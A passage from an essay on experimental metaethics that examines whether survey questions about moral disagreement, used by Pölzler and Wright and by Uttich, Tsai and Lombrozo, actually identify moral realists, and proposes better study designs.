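The written explanations don't settle what participants had in mind. Pölzler and Wright quote some they consider representative. One participant wrote that "there is not one universal code of morality", and that senses of morality come from several sources, such as society and personal experience. Another wrote that morality depends on a person's opinion and the culture they grew up in. These participants may be describing what makes moral claims true, or only where people get their moral opinions, and a realist can agree that those come from upbringing. In a pilot study, the researchers had tried to find out whether people take moral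 truth to mean correspondence with facts. Participants' explanations showed such serious misunderstandings that the researchers gave up and settled for wording that steers people towards that meaning.

Researchers could easily measure how much the teaching matters by giving the same tasks to three randomly chosen groups: one with no lesson, one with the lesson Pölzler and Wright used, and one with a lesson of the same length written by a realist. Similar answers from all three groups would largely remove the worry that the lesson influences what people say. Pölzler and Wright varied the order of the general and particular tasks and found no effect, but that doesn't test the influence of the lesson.

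### Giving the same people both kinds of question

Researchers can test directly what the 2011 question measures by giving people that question together with a different measure of objectivism and seeing whether the answers agree. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo (2014), in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, came closest to this with 384 Americans recruited online. They kept the 2011 question and its seven-point scale. Some participants read that a friend of theirs thinks slavery is morally wrong and that someone else disagrees. That person is either Allison, an ordinary student from the participant's town, or Jessica, who lives in the eighteenth-century United States, where most people accept slavery. Others read about votes for women or same-sex marriage.

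The average rating was 4.84 for the contemporary judge and 4.62 for the historical one. The drop is statistically significant and in the same direction as in 2011, but at 0.22 points it is only about a quarter of the usual drop from Sam to the Mamilon. Distance in time may matter less than distance in culture. People may also see their own country's past as a stage it has outgrown. Participants mostly agreed that there has been moral progress on slavery (5.5 out of 7), and those who believed in progress on such particular issues also tended to say that one of the two judges must be wrong.

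On the second measure, adapted from Goodwin and Darley, participants rated whether a statement such as "slavery is not morally wrong" was better described as true or false, or as an opinion. Both measures used seven-point scales and concerned the same issues, but they correlated at only .27, so each accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. The size of a person's drop from Allison to Jessica had almost no correlation with the second measure (−.005).

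Uttich and colleagues had expected people who were more influenced by the historical setting to be more likely to call moral claims opinions. The result is less surprising if, as Pölzler argues, the answer "opinion" at best identifies noncognitivists. Uttich and colleagues suggest that the two measures may roughly capture relativism and noncognitivism. They also consider the possibility that people hold several partial theories of morality, each about particular practices such as slavery or marriage, instead of a single theory that covers everything.

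Their comparison therefore shows that the 2011 question and the Princeton one are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show which of them, if either, identifies realists. To find out, the same participants would have to answer the 2011 question about Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar and then a question like Wright's, about whether the act's wrongness depends on what anyone thinks. Wright's own two tasks resemble this pairing, but Beebe reports the share of mixed answers to each task separately, and none of Wright's issues involved a judge from a described culture. Pölzler and Wright gave the same people a disagreement between cultures and a choice of theories, but they too report the results task by task. Their data contain the number of people who both said that a foreigner must be mistaken and chose secular realism from the list, but their paper doesn't give it.
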